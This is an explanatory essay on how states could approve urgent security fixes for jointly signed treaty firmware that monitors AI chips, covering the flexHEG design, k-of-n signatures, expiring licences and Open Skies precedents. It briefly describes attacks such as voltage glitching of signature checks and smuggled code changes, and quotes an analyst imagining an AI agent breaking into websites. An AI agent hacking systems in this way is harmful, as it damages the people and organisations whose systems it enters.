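# Emergency security patches for treaty monitoring firmware that several states must approve

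## Why an urgent fix is hard when several states must approve it

Treaty monitoring firmware is the low-level software inside a device that checks, or sometimes enforces, compliance with an international agreement. For an agreement on artificial intelligence, the device would probably sit in a data centre beside the specialized chips that train and run large AI models, and report on what those chips do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of device: taps that intercept the data passing between chips, and analogue sensors that record things like power use. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) proposes purpose-built verification hardware in data centres, plus a separate data centre, checked by all parties, that can run computations on sensitive material without exposing it.

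Firmware, like all software, contains mistakes, and some of them let an attacker in. A laptop maker can write a fix and send it out, but a treaty monitor cannot work that way. If one government could change the firmware alone, it could change what the monitor reports, and no rival would believe the readings. So the obvious design requires several states to approve every change, which blocks hostile changes but also delays urgent fixes.

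### A flaw found on 1 March

Suppose seven states, A to G, have agreed to put the same model of monitor on their AI chips. Some of the monitors are in a data centre in state A. For these monitors, A is the inspected state, which means that they monitor its chips and it has physical custody of them. All seven states are also approvers, so each one's cryptographic signature counts towards authorizing an update. A monitor accepts new firmware once any five approvers have signed it. The treaty, the device and the dates are invented.

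On 1 March a researcher finds a flaw.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | A researcher finds the flaw. The exposure window is open by now. |
| 4 March | 3 | The report reaches the treaty's technical office. |
| 14 March | 13 | Engineers finish writing a fix. |
| 15 March | 14 | The seven approvers receive the fix. The review window opens. |
| 14 April | 44 | The fifth signature arrives. The review window closes. |
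| 15 April | 45 | Technicians start installing the fix. |
| 30 May | 90 | The last device runs the new firmware. The exposure window closes. |

The exposure window runs from the moment someone can exploit the flaw until the last affected device is fixed or no longer relied on. Here it lasts at least 90 days, and it may be much longer because someone else could have found the flaw the previous autumn without reporting it. The review window, the time approvers have to examine a proposed update before it can take effect, is 30 days.

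Most arguments about emergency patching concern the 30 days of approval, which are only a third of the 90 days of exposure. Finishing approval in three days would cut exposure to 63 days. That is worthwhile, but most of the remaining time is spent on technicians travelling to data centres, which no change to the signing rule will speed up. Under the definition, exposure also ends if the other states stop relying on the monitor. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often replace technical methods. Inspectors who arrive on 6 March would end the dependence on a faulty device long before any state had signed the patch.

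### What the signatures protect

Engineers write a fix as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into the machine code that the device runs. The engineers then compute a hash of the machine code, which is a short string of characters that identifies the file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file that matches a modern hash. Seven governments can therefore confirm that they are discussing the same update by comparing the hashes of their copies.

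A digital signature ties a state to the file's hash. State C keeps one long number secret, its private key, and gives everyone a matching public key. It uses the private key to sign the hash. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of C's private key signed exactly this file. The monitor is built with all seven states' public keys. When an update arrives, the monitor computes the hash, checks each signature against it, and installs the update if at least five are valid. This is k-of-n approval, with k = 5 and n = 7. Requiring unanimity means setting k = n.

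A signature shows only who approved which file, and a government can sign a file it has barely looked at. Reviewers also read source code, but the monitor runs machine code, which might not match that source. Reproducible builds solve this problem by letting independent parties compile the same source and compare the results.

Even after a fix is released, the flawed old firmware still carries five genuine signatures. State A could therefore install the fix in April and restore the old version in June, after the technicians have left. Rollback protection stops a device from returning to an older firmware version, typically with a hardware counter that only goes up.

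State B, a continent away, relies on attestation to confirm that the last device runs the new version on 30 May. In attestation, the device reports its firmware version and signs the report with its own private key, so the report is trustworthy only if the key stays inside the device. Scher and Thiergart raise this problem for chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracts a chip's key can fake where it is. Someone with a monitoring device's key could fake its version number in the same way. If the flaw being patched exposes that key, attestation can't reliably confirm that the patch was installed.

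### Who wants the fix

State A may well benefit from the flaw in its monitors, whereas a laptop owner who puts off a patch gains nothing from the flaw. State A also controls the doors, the power supply and the network cable. Scher and Thiergart assume that attempts to subvert verification will come from well-resourced states, which is the right assumption here. Such a state can do a great deal of work in 90 days. It can also prolong the 90 days without refusing anything, by citing visa delays and data centre safety rules.

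The treaty is also reciprocal, so each of the seven states is inspected on its own territory and must approve fixes for the equipment used in all seven. When D's government considers a fix, it weighs what the flaw lets its rivals do against what the flaw lets D do, and the result depends on the type of flaw.

Suppose seven states must approve a fix for a flaw that lets an inspected state falsify readings, so that chips which spent a month on a forbidden training run show up as idle. If the concern is state A's monitors, the other six states will want the flaw fixed within days, but A gains from every day of delay. A can stall on respectable grounds by asking for more testing or questioning the competence of whoever wrote the fix. Its objections might also be correct, but the other states are unlikely to believe A's engineers even if they find a real problem with the update.

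The states' interests are more closely aligned when the flaw lets an outsider disable or imitate the monitor. The other states lose their readings, and State A comes under suspicion for a gap it didn't cause. If the monitor also enforces limits on the chips, an attack might shut down State A's data centre entirely. Nearly everyone therefore wants a quick patch, but the attacker gains from delay, as does any member that privately wants the treaty to fail. State A also has some incentive to delay, though a smaller one, because it can blame hackers for any gap in the record until the flaw is fixed.

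When a flaw leaks the inspected state's secrets, the states' interests reverse. A wants the fix immediately, while the intelligence services of B to G may want a longer review so that they can exploit the leak. The secrets could be serious, since Harack and colleagues plan for treaties that cover even AI used by militaries and spy agencies. They call the tension between showing compliance and staying secure the central political challenge for some of these agreements. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information. A could protect itself in the meantime by unplugging the monitor, but to the other states this would look the same as hiding a violation.

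An urgent fix is also hard when the flaw is in the signing system itself. For example, a bug might make the monitor accept two signatures when it should require five, or a thief might have copied several states' private keys. States that can't forge approvals want a fast repair, but whoever can forge them gains from delay, and the others may not know who that is. A monitor that accepts forged approvals will also install a forged patch as readily as the real one, so the states may have to replace parts by hand, with people from several governments present.

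Barring the inspected state from voting on patches to its own monitors seems right when a flaw allows falsified readings, but not when it leaks that state's secrets. In that case, the rule would take the vote from the one state the flaw is hurting and leave the decision to states that may be reading those secrets.

### Two errors

The approvers can err by leaving a real flaw open or by installing a smuggled change, which is a harmful alteration hidden in a supposed fix. An emergency is a good time to attempt a smuggled change, because reviewers are in a hurry and a government that asks for another week looks as if it wants to exploit the flaw.

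Requiring more signatures makes it harder to install a malicious update but easier to block a necessary one. Under k-of-n approval, any k states acting together can install whatever they like, and any n − k + 1 states can block an update by refusing to sign. If five of seven states must sign, five can install a malicious update and three can block a fix. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so each additional state needed to install an update reduces the number needed to block one by one. Under unanimity, a single state can block any update.

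Most approvers will be overworked rather than conspiring or obstructing. Suppose the review window is short, and each approver has an 80% chance of signing a genuine fix before the deadline. Suppose also that a hidden alteration gets past half of those who would otherwise sign, so each approver has a 40% chance of signing a patch that contains one. If the seven approvers act independently, the chances of approval are as follows.

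| Signatures required | Genuine fix passes in time | Smuggled change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 99.5% | 58% |
| 5 of 7 | 85% | 10% |
| 7 of 7 | 21% | 0.2% |

The inputs are made up, and different ones would change every figure. Requiring more signatures would still lower both columns, but the treaty works best when one is high and the other is low.

A hostile state that tries to smuggle in a change will sign it, which under the five-of-seven rule raises the change's chance of approval from 10% to 18%. If a state refuses to sign a genuine fix because it wants to keep the flaw, the fix's chance of approval drops from 85% to 66%. These figures assume that states decide independently, which is optimistic because allies share experts and tend to sign together. Seven signatures may therefore represent only three or four real reviews.

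The other setting is the length of the review window, which involves the same trade-off. Reviewers given a month will catch alterations they would miss in three days, and more of them will finish the review. But the flaw stays open for that month, while seven governments hold a fix that reveals where it is, and attackers can use that information quickly.

A treaty can reduce both the risk of approving a harmful patch and the risk of delaying a good one. It can require emergency updates to be small, since a ten-line fix is easier to check than a ten-thousand-line one. It can also require reproducible builds or keep a standing team of reviewers who already know the code. But it still has to choose how many signatures a patch needs and how many days reviewers have, and changing either number lowers one risk while raising the other.

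### AI agreements in late 2026

No government has to make that choice yet. As of early December 2026, the United States and China have published nothing, in force or under negotiation, that provides for jointly approved monitoring firmware. Their published commitments don't mention monitoring devices.

The United States and China have only a dialogue on AI. In September they discussed AI for the first time under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, suggested that the channel would likely be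 used if an AI agent broke into websites in either country. He added that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report such incidents.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both presidents want humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance with it, according to TechRadar's *Trump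 and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that a further round of the US-China AI dialogue was due on 27 November. No outcome appears to have become public by early December. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent had said beforehand that he expected the two sides to swap methods for testing advanced models before release. That exchange would be useful, but it falls far short of sharing a device with seven keys in it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

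The hardware isn't ready either. In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, though they thought a few years of serious effort could change that. Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around both on-chip features and attached monitors until research made substantial progress, and noted that many of the technologies were still unbuilt or had never been stress-tested. States therefore have time to settle the emergency procedure before they need it. The most complete proposal to start from is flexHEG, a design for secure processors that would sit alongside AI chips and run only firmware that the parties had jointly signed.

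## The flexHEG design: firmware updates signed by several states

The researcher David Dalrymple came up with the concept of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part report on it, published in April 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the overview. Each AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a smaller guarantee processor, which sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read the data and instructions passing in either direction. The guarantee processor can stop the AI chip from working. It can also sign statements about what the chip has done, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train. If someone cuts into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys on both chips. The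 circuit can also blow microscopic fuses to permanently disable the AI chip.

Under a verification agreement, these devices would only report, and governments would respond to violations by other means. Under a ruleset agreement, the devices would also block forbidden computations, such as training a model above a set size before it has passed safety checks. The firmware on the guarantee processor determines whether the reports are true and the rules are enforced, so whoever controls its updates could falsify the reports or disable the rules.

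Dalrymple's original plan would have limited the harm a bad update could do. It called for devices with no software bugs and a permanent bottom layer of firmware that would restrict all later updates, for example by blocking any that added new ways to spy on owners. Petrie and colleagues judged this infeasible, at least for early versions, because engineers would have to get the permanent layer right at the first attempt, and somebody would have to define "backdoor" precisely enough for a machine to detect one. Without that layer, the main safeguard against a harmful update is the requirement that certain states sign it.

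### How a device checks the signatures

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, set out the check in a few lines of pseudocode, a program written for people to read. The device already holds the approvers' public keys and the number k. It receives a firmware file and a list of signatures, each with the name of the supposed signer, and then works through these steps:

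1. Compute the hash of the firmware file.
2. Start an empty list of approvers who have validly signed.
3. Take the next signature. If the signer isn't an approver, or is already on the list, skip it.
4. Check the signature against the hash, using that approver's public key. If it is valid, add the approver to the list.
5. Accept the update as soon as the list contains k approvers. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

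Suppose k is five, and a file arrives with signatures from A, B, B again, a company that isn't an approver, C, D and E. The device skips B's second signature and the company's, counts E's as the fifth, and accepts the file.

The pseudocode doesn't check the firmware's age or version number, so other parts of the device have to handle expiry and rollback protection. An attacker can also make a device without the right defences accept an unsigned file by disturbing the voltage at the exact moment of the signature check. Designers commonly defend against this by repeating the check several times. The inspected state has custody of the device and could attempt such an attack, though it would first have to get past the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

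The flexHEG proposal also suggests requiring different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might take a supermajority, while changing a value in a settings file, within a range fixed beforehand, might take a smaller majority. This is of limited help in an emergency, because a security fix usually contains new code and so needs the larger number. But engineers could prepare by adding a switch to the settings file that turns off a feature such as remote maintenance. If that feature had a flaw, a smaller majority could turn it off within days while the full repair went through the normal process. The device would have to determine for itself which kind of update it had received, because anyone smuggling in new code would label it a settings change.

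An update could also change the list of approvers or the value of k. Petrie and Aarne consider this flexibility useful, but it means that a few altered lines hidden in a rushed fix could give one state control over every later update. A fast procedure should therefore never be able to change the list.

### Unanimous approval and firmware that expires

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers who should sign updates. In its basic configuration, every approver must sign every update, and the approvers would be a small set of major states or groups of states. Smaller states could form a bloc that acts as a single approver.

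Each update also has a limited lifetime, which the device tracks with an internal clock. When that time runs out, the device locks down unless the approvers have replaced the firmware or extended its lifetime. Aarne and Petrie give three months as an example, and perhaps one month for the first versions so that engineers can quickly patch early bugs.

States cannot rely on ordering devices to update, because the owner controls what information reaches a device and can block any such order. For the same reason, Petrie and colleagues argue that the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it.

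However, every AI chip in the system will lock down when the current firmware version expires. As that date approaches, a single approver could refuse to sign the next update until the others give in to its demands. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current version's lifetime.

The flexHEG proposal favours unanimity because no group can use the system to pursue its own political goals if every approver must consent to a new rule. But the approver most willing to take risks then effectively sets the level of caution for everyone, and agreement takes longer as more approvers join.

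Under a supermajority rule, several states could combine against one, perhaps by slowing down a type of chip used mainly in that state or by trying to force it to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to foresee this and insist on enough votes to block updates alone, which would bring back the veto. (They put that number at n − k, which is one too few.) They also see an argument for supermajorities, which could restrain a state that was becoming too powerful. States might accept such a rule if none knew which would be outvoted.

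The argument for unanimity is persuasive for rules but less so for security fixes, because a patch that prevents false readings doesn't single out anyone's chips. But rules and fixes arrive in the same kind of file, so a state could slow down a rival's chips with a change it presents as a fix. Approvers can safely relax unanimity for fixes only if they can confirm that each one does nothing beyond correcting the flaw.

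### How long a flaw could stay open

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw, engineers have a fix ready the same day, and every approver signs within 14 days. Operators still don't have to install it right away. If a device's 90-day lifetime restarted just before the last signature arrived, it can run the flawed version for another 90 days, and the exposure window reaches 104 days. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that if devices need a new licence every three months, operators can ignore an update for that long.

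Some devices would take less than 104 days. If expiry dates are spread evenly and every operator waits as long as possible, half of the devices will still have the flaw on day 59. If all devices expire on the same calendar date instead, the delay depends on how far away that date is. The table gives the worst case for different approval times and lifetimes.

| Time to approve the fix | Exposure with a 30-day lifetime | Exposure with a 90-day lifetime |
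|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 33 days | 93 days |
| 14 days | 44 days | 104 days |
| 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |

Cutting approval from 14 days to three saves 11 days, while cutting the lifetime from 90 days to 30 saves 60. But the approvers can't shorten a lifetime they have already granted, because the owner can block the message that would shorten it. They have to choose short lifetimes before anyone knows of a flaw, and do the work of frequent renewals even when nothing is wrong.

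States could avoid the wait under a verification agreement, where devices only report. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough in that case, because each report shows which guarantees the device was checking. Other states could stop relying on reports from the flawed version as soon as they learned of the problem, though they would then have no readings until the inspected state updated. Under a ruleset agreement, states would still be relying on the flawed devices to restrain their rival.

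### When an approver refuses to sign

The 104-day figure also depends on every approver signing. Suppose there are seven approvers, a majority can grant extensions, and one state refuses to sign the fix. Installing the fix requires all seven signatures, but extending the flawed version for another three months requires only four. Each time the firmware expires, the other six states must either extend it, knowing it is flawed, or let their own AI chips lock down. They would probably extend it, because idle data centres are expensive. The basic configuration doesn't limit the number of extensions, so the exposure window could last as long as the disagreement.

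An extension adds no new code, so it can't introduce a hidden change. A lower approval threshold for extensions is therefore reasonable as far as tampering is concerned, but the approvers still have to decide whether the existing code is safe enough to keep.

The refusing state may also be the one exploiting the flaw. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then withholds its signature. Without extensions, its rivals' chips would lock down while its own kept running. With extensions, the rivals' chips would keep running, but under rules that no longer bound the refusing state. Aarne and Petrie worry that other states might take drastic and destabilizing actions in response, and that the possibility alone could lead key states to reject a ruleset agreement.

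A simple model in the same report gives a sense of what is at stake. Two states have an agreement, and each values keeping it at 1. Winning an AI race is worth W, and both losing it and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. If one state defects, a race follows that ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the state that defected first wins with probability q. Neither state gains by defecting as long as

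W × (1 − p) × q < 1.

With W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the agreement is stable if q is below about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie suggest that q would be close to 0.5 if the other side detects the defection quickly. A state that could exploit a flaw for three months or more would presumably have a higher q, but the model has no term for time, so it can't show how much higher. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the threshold falls to about 0.56, and even a modest head start could make defection worthwhile.

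They conclude that a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a ruleset agreement. States that detect cheating under a verification agreement can abandon their own restrictions immediately. Under a ruleset agreement, their chips would keep enforcing the old rules while the cheating state built up its lead.

Aarne and Petrie also consider treating the veto as a benefit, since AI development would then need the consent of all the major states. That view is defensible for new training rules or lifetime extensions. It doesn't justify vetoing a security fix, because AI development would probably continue on faulty devices.

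### Installing late, or not at all

If a single approving state can grant an extension, it can publicly sign the fix and then avoid it by secretly extending the old version for some of its own data centres. The devices there cannot detect that a newer version exists.

A state can also install the fix late. With rollback protection, the last state to update can exploit the flaw after the others no longer can. Aarne and Petrie raise this problem for new rules, but it applies equally to a flaw that lets states break existing rules. A state that installs the fix on day 15 could be at a disadvantage until day 104, so every state has a reason to wait for the others.

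Fallback firmware could leave a flaw open even longer. Some versions of the design include a baseline ruleset that a device reverts to when its normal firmware expires. It would permit small-scale computing and perhaps some work that authorities had already declared safe. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights, because the approvers couldn't take it away. It would also make expiry less drastic, which might persuade states to accept k-of-n approval for everything else. But because the approvers couldn't revoke the fallback, fixing a flaw in it would require the users' cooperation, which Petrie and Aarne call a major downside.

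Suppose the baseline ruleset allows unrestricted work on small clusters of chips, and a bug makes a very large cluster look small. Expiry usually removes faulty firmware, but in this case an owner could deliberately let the normal firmware expire, drop to the baseline and exploit the bug indefinitely.

### Licences, attestation and signing devices

Petrie and Aarne would counter slow installation with licences that specify a minimum firmware version. A device stops working if it goes too long without a new licence, or if its firmware is older than the licence allows. The licences can be much shorter than the three months in their example. With weekly licences and 14 days for approval, the worst case falls from 104 days to 21.

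Weekly renewal would burden operators, especially in secret facilities with no internet connection. But the licences can arrive by any route, including a data diode, which is a link that lets data travel in only one direction. The facility could receive licences this way without risking its secrets leaking out through the same link.

The states would still have to decide who issues the licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that no government alone could shut down a rival's chips. Under that rule, a single friendly government could keep issuing licences that permit the flawed version. Requiring more signatures would prevent this but make it easier to withhold licences as leverage. Aarne and Petrie describe the same trade-off for extensions. If two of three approvers must agree to an extension, two can collude to coerce the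 third by refusing it an extension.

Attestation would help other states find out who hasn't installed a fix, but only for devices they know about. A government could claim that some chips had been lost in transit while running them in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could rebuild confidence by verifiably denying licences to missing chips. This works only if the flaw hasn't disabled the part of the device that checks licences.

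To prevent secret extensions, the flexHEG design would keep each approver's private key inside a separate guarantee processor. This signing device would put a serial number or time on everything it signed and would refuse to sign conflicting updates or extensions. The details are left to future research, but some would matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose the approvers extend the current firmware by 90 days on 1 March, and engineers finish an urgent fix on 10 March. If the signing devices treat any overlap as a conflict, they will reject the fix until 30 May. The devices would need an exception for updates that replace an earlier version. They might also run the same firmware as the monitors, in which case the flaw could affect them too.

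Another proposal in the report could reduce the harm from a flaw before a fix exists. Rival blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock down whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie intend this as a defence against backdoors, but it could also make some accidental flaws cause visible shutdowns instead of false reports. The blocs would have to write their firmware separately, since two copies of the same code would have the same bugs. They might then have two sets of firmware to review and patch.

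### No separate path for urgent fixes

There is no separate emergency path in the overview by Petrie and colleagues, the technical report's update process or the appendix containing the basic configuration. The appendix treats firmware updates and rule changes as the same thing, so a one-line repair needs the same signatures as a new limit on AI training. Its main remedy for bugs is a short lifetime, which pushes operators to install a signed fix but doesn't help get the fix signed.

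Still, states could build an emergency path from the design's existing features. Devices can require different numbers of signatures for different kinds of update, and Petrie and Aarne allow approval to depend on further conditions. Each update also specifies its own lifetime. The approvers could therefore agree in advance to accept fewer signatures for a provisional patch that expires after a few weeks unless all of them ratify it.

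### The upgrade path in Strong Federations

*Strong Federations* (Dilley, Poelstra and colleagues, 2016) describes an older design that doesn't require unanimity. It is a payment network connected to Bitcoin and run by a fixed group of organizations that don't trust one another. In Liquid, the first such network, the members are currency exchanges, and a transfer goes through if 8 of 11 agree. The members keep their keys in tamper-resistant hardware in several countries, so they face some of the same problems as the parties to a treaty.

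Under the proposed upgrade path, a software provider writes an update and sends it to the members, and an outside auditor may review it. Each member checks the provider's signature and the auditor's, if there is one. Members can also review the code themselves. Those that approve the update sign it and return their signatures to the provider. Once a supermajority has signed, the provider packages the update, its documentation and the signatures together, and each member checks and installs the package.

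A single member therefore can't block a fix, whereas it could under flexHEG's basic configuration. An outvoted member doesn't have to install the fix either, because Dilley and colleagues want every code change to be opt-in. That may be acceptable among exchanges with their own money in the network, but in a treaty it would let the inspected state decline the fix for its own monitors. A treaty that used this upgrade process would also need expiring firmware or licences.

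The outside auditor is worth borrowing because it would give overworked approvers at least one thorough review to consult, but rival governments would first have to agree on an auditor. Letting the provider both write the update and collect the signatures is riskier, because it could delay a fix by holding back the finished package. Because a flexHEG device checks the signatures itself, anyone could collect and deliver them.

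A payment network can also shut down more easily than a treaty's monitors can. Dilley and colleagues treat continued operation as secondary, because most people would rather get their money back late than lose it quickly to a thief. If attackers compromise too many members, the network should stop. States that stopped their monitors would lose either the use of their AI chips or the ability to see what their rivals were doing.

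The upgrade path was still future work in 2016. It has no deadlines or faster version for urgent flaws, and it assumes participants are honest. Dilley and colleagues concede that a group of colluding members could reject any upgrade, and they leave preventing this to later research.

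## Open Skies and IAEA safeguards: how existing treaties approve monitoring equipment

Rival states have long had to agree on which monitoring equipment to trust, although no treaty device yet holds several governments' keys. Under the Treaty on Open Skies, experts from many governments jointly examined each new type of observation aircraft, and any participating government could stop it from flying. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks states' declarations about their nuclear material, authorizes its own equipment without collecting signatures from states.

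### What an Open Skies certification involved

The 1992 Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military sites. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Open Skies*, but the other members have stayed.

An observed state wants assurance that the cameras won't record more than it agreed to show, so the *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) limits optical and video cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, infrared scanners to 50 centimetres and radar to three metres. The physicist Spitzer explains in *The Open Skies Treaty as a transparency regime* (2018) that negotiators wanted observers to recognize military vehicles without studying details such as a tank's antenna.

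Members had to certify each type of aircraft and its sensors before that type could make observation flights. The owner had to present only one aircraft of each type if the others carried identical sensors, much as one signed firmware file covers every monitor of the same model. Annex D of the *Treaty on Open Skies* (Likumi.lv) sets out the steps.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| At least 60 days before | The owner tells all members when and where the examination will take place, and which aircraft and sensors it covers. |
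| About 50 days before | Other members say whether they will take part. |
| 30 days before | Participating members name their experts and give their travel plans. |
| 14 days before | The owner sends descriptions and photographs of each sensor, with operating instructions. |
| During the examination | Experts spend up to three eight-hour periods with the aircraft on the ground, then observe one test flight. |
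| Afterwards | The owner and the participants analyse the data and write a joint report. |

Under Open Skies, 60 days' notice preceded an examination of about a week, and the experts had the detailed sensor descriptions for only the last 14 days of the notice period. Much of the rest of that period went on passports and travel. Approvers of a firmware fix could save most of that time, because a file can reach seven capitals in minutes.

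On the ground, experts could have compartments opened and ask for a demonstration of each sensor. They could also take measurements and notes, which the owner had no right to inspect. In the air, the aircraft photographed a pattern of black and white bars of different widths. The experts determined the camera's resolution from the narrowest bar they could make out on the film, then calculated how low the aircraft could fly without breaking the 30-centimetre resolution limit.

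The striped pattern works well as a test because experts from hostile governments can look at the same negative and count the same bars. Firmware has no equivalent, because a hidden alteration can stay inactive through every test and start working on a date its author chose. Annex D also has no procedure for examining software, so it offers little guidance on the hardest part of reviewing a patch.

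Because an owner could also alter an aircraft after certification, the observed state could spend up to eight hours before a flight checking that the aircraft and its sensors still matched the certified ones. The annexes, as published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), list the tools its inspectors could bring, including X-ray and ultrasonic imaging equipment and a data analyser. These inspections served the purpose that attestation would serve for firmware, but foreign experts examined the equipment themselves instead of relying on a signed report from it.

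### Unanimity among those who took part

In the joint report, the owner and the participating states had to answer a fixed list of technical questions, such as whether the sensors met the resolution limits. The aircraft could fly only once they agreed on the report's contents, and they had no deadline for resolving disagreements. Members that had stayed away had no right to reject the report. If no other state took part, the owner ran the test flight and wrote the report alone.

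This rule deals well with governments that are merely slow. In the earlier example with seven approvers, unanimity let a genuine fix through only 21% of the time, because one late government was enough to stop it. Suppose instead that late governments lose their say, as absent ones did under Open Skies. A genuine fix then passes unless somebody objects to it. A smuggled change passes only if no government catches it. On the earlier figures, each government has a 40% chance of finishing its review in time and catching it, so the chance that all seven miss it is

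0.6⁷ ≈ 0.03, or about 3%.

Under five-of-seven approval, the smuggled change had a 10% chance of approval. The Open Skies rule therefore makes both errors less likely, as long as nobody objects in bad faith. But under the Open Skies rule, a single hostile government that takes part can block a genuine fix, which it couldn't do alone under five-of-seven approval.

A monitoring device couldn't safely apply this rule by itself, because the inspected state could block a rival's objection and make that rival look absent. Someone outside the device would have to record which governments had reviewed the fix, and the device would need signed proof of that record.

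### Russia's Tu-214ON in September 2018

The best-known refusal under this procedure concerned digital cameras. Commercial survey firms began replacing film with digital cameras around 2000, but according to Spitzer the treaty's members did not agree on rules for certifying them until May 2010. They first needed several years to develop reliable ways to measure a digital camera's resolution. Russia was the first to have a digital system certified, in 2014.

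When Russia announced plans in 2016 to put a new digital sensor on another of its aircraft, Pentagon officials and members of Congress warned that it would collect more than American equipment could, Defense News reported. Treaty members nevertheless approved an upgraded Russian camera for two aircraft that year. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that Russia then put the same camera on a new aircraft, the Tu-214ON.

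From 2 to 11 September 2018, 72 experts from 23 states examined the Tu-214ON at Kubinka airfield near Moscow, according to TASS's *US refuses to certify Russian plane for Open Skies Treaty inspections*. The treaty set a limit of 40 experts unless members agreed to more. At the end, 22 delegations signed the certification document and the United States declined.

Russia responded the next day. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quoted Sergei Ryzhkov, head of Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, as saying that the American delegation's leader had given no reasons for the refusal and had cited direct instructions from Washington. Ryzhkov called the refusal a breach of the treaty. He said the United States was putting politics above the aircraft's compliance and could not tolerate having fallen five to seven years behind Russia.

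The United States gave a much shorter account a week after the refusal. On 18 September Andrea Thompson, the State Department's top arms control official, told a Senate committee that the United States "had to consult with some additional technical experts". She promised a decision within 24 hours but didn't say what the experts were discussing or why they hadn't discussed it earlier. The United States told the other members on 19 September that it would certify the aircraft, and formally did so on 24 September. A State Department official said experts from the United States and its allies had confirmed that the aircraft and sensor met every requirement.

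The two accounts are compatible. Washington could have told its delegation not to sign because it wanted more technical advice, or it could have used technical advice as an excuse to make a political point. In November of that year, Spitzer noted that the reasons were still not public. The camera's earlier approval makes a last-minute technical worry less plausible, though fitting a camera to a new aircraft can raise new questions.

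Ryzhkov's claim of a breach is also hard to settle from the text. Annex D allows for participants failing to agree and doesn't require a dissenting state to give its reasons. But the report covers only technical questions, so a purely political refusal would have gone against its purpose.

The Open Skies Treaty had stricter rules for prohibiting observation flights. A state that prohibited one over its territory had to record the reason immediately and send every member a written explanation within seven days. A firmware treaty should apply the same rule to refused patches, with a deadline of perhaps two days. A government could still invent a reason, but the other states' engineers could check a specific technical objection.

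### Flights that stopped for another reason

The American refusal lasted 13 days and prevented no observation flights, because a separate dispute had already stopped regular flights for the whole of 2018. Members had to agree each year on how many flights each could make over the others, and Georgia wouldn't accept any distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory. Georgia objected because of Russia's recognition of Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions, as independent states. Members settled the 2019 distribution on 22 October 2018, after Russia stopped asking for a flight over Georgia. Reif (2019) reports in *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* that the only treaty flight of 2018 was a special one over eastern Ukraine on 6 December.

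The 13 days can't be used to estimate how long a state would delay an urgent fix, because the United States was holding up an aircraft that had no regular flights to make, and Russia had other certified aircraft. A government benefiting from a flaw would have a much stronger reason to delay the fix.

The quota dispute also casts doubt on automatic fallbacks. Under the treaty, if members couldn't agree on a state's quotas within three weeks, the previous year's distribution for that state was supposed to continue, but flights stopped anyway. Expiring firmware would be harder to ignore than a treaty clause because the device itself would enforce the rule.

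Spitzer describes an even longer deadlock. The Open Skies Consultative Commission, the members' joint decision-making body, acts by consensus, so any member can block a decision. From January 2011 to July 2012 it could make no decisions because Greece and Turkey disagreed over whether its agendas should mention Cyprus's application to join. If the rules on digital cameras had come up eight months later, this dispute would have blocked them too. Certifications didn't normally need the commission's approval. Firmware fixes shouldn't need the approval of a treaty's general political body either, because a dispute about membership could then leave a security flaw open for 18 months.

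### Repairing a sensor and replacing it

Open Skies members could restore approved equipment more easily than they could change it. If a state believed a sensor no longer matched the certified version, it notified the other members, and the owner had to repair, adjust or replace the sensor. The state could also ask for a demonstration the next time the aircraft was used. The issue went to the commission only if doubts remained.

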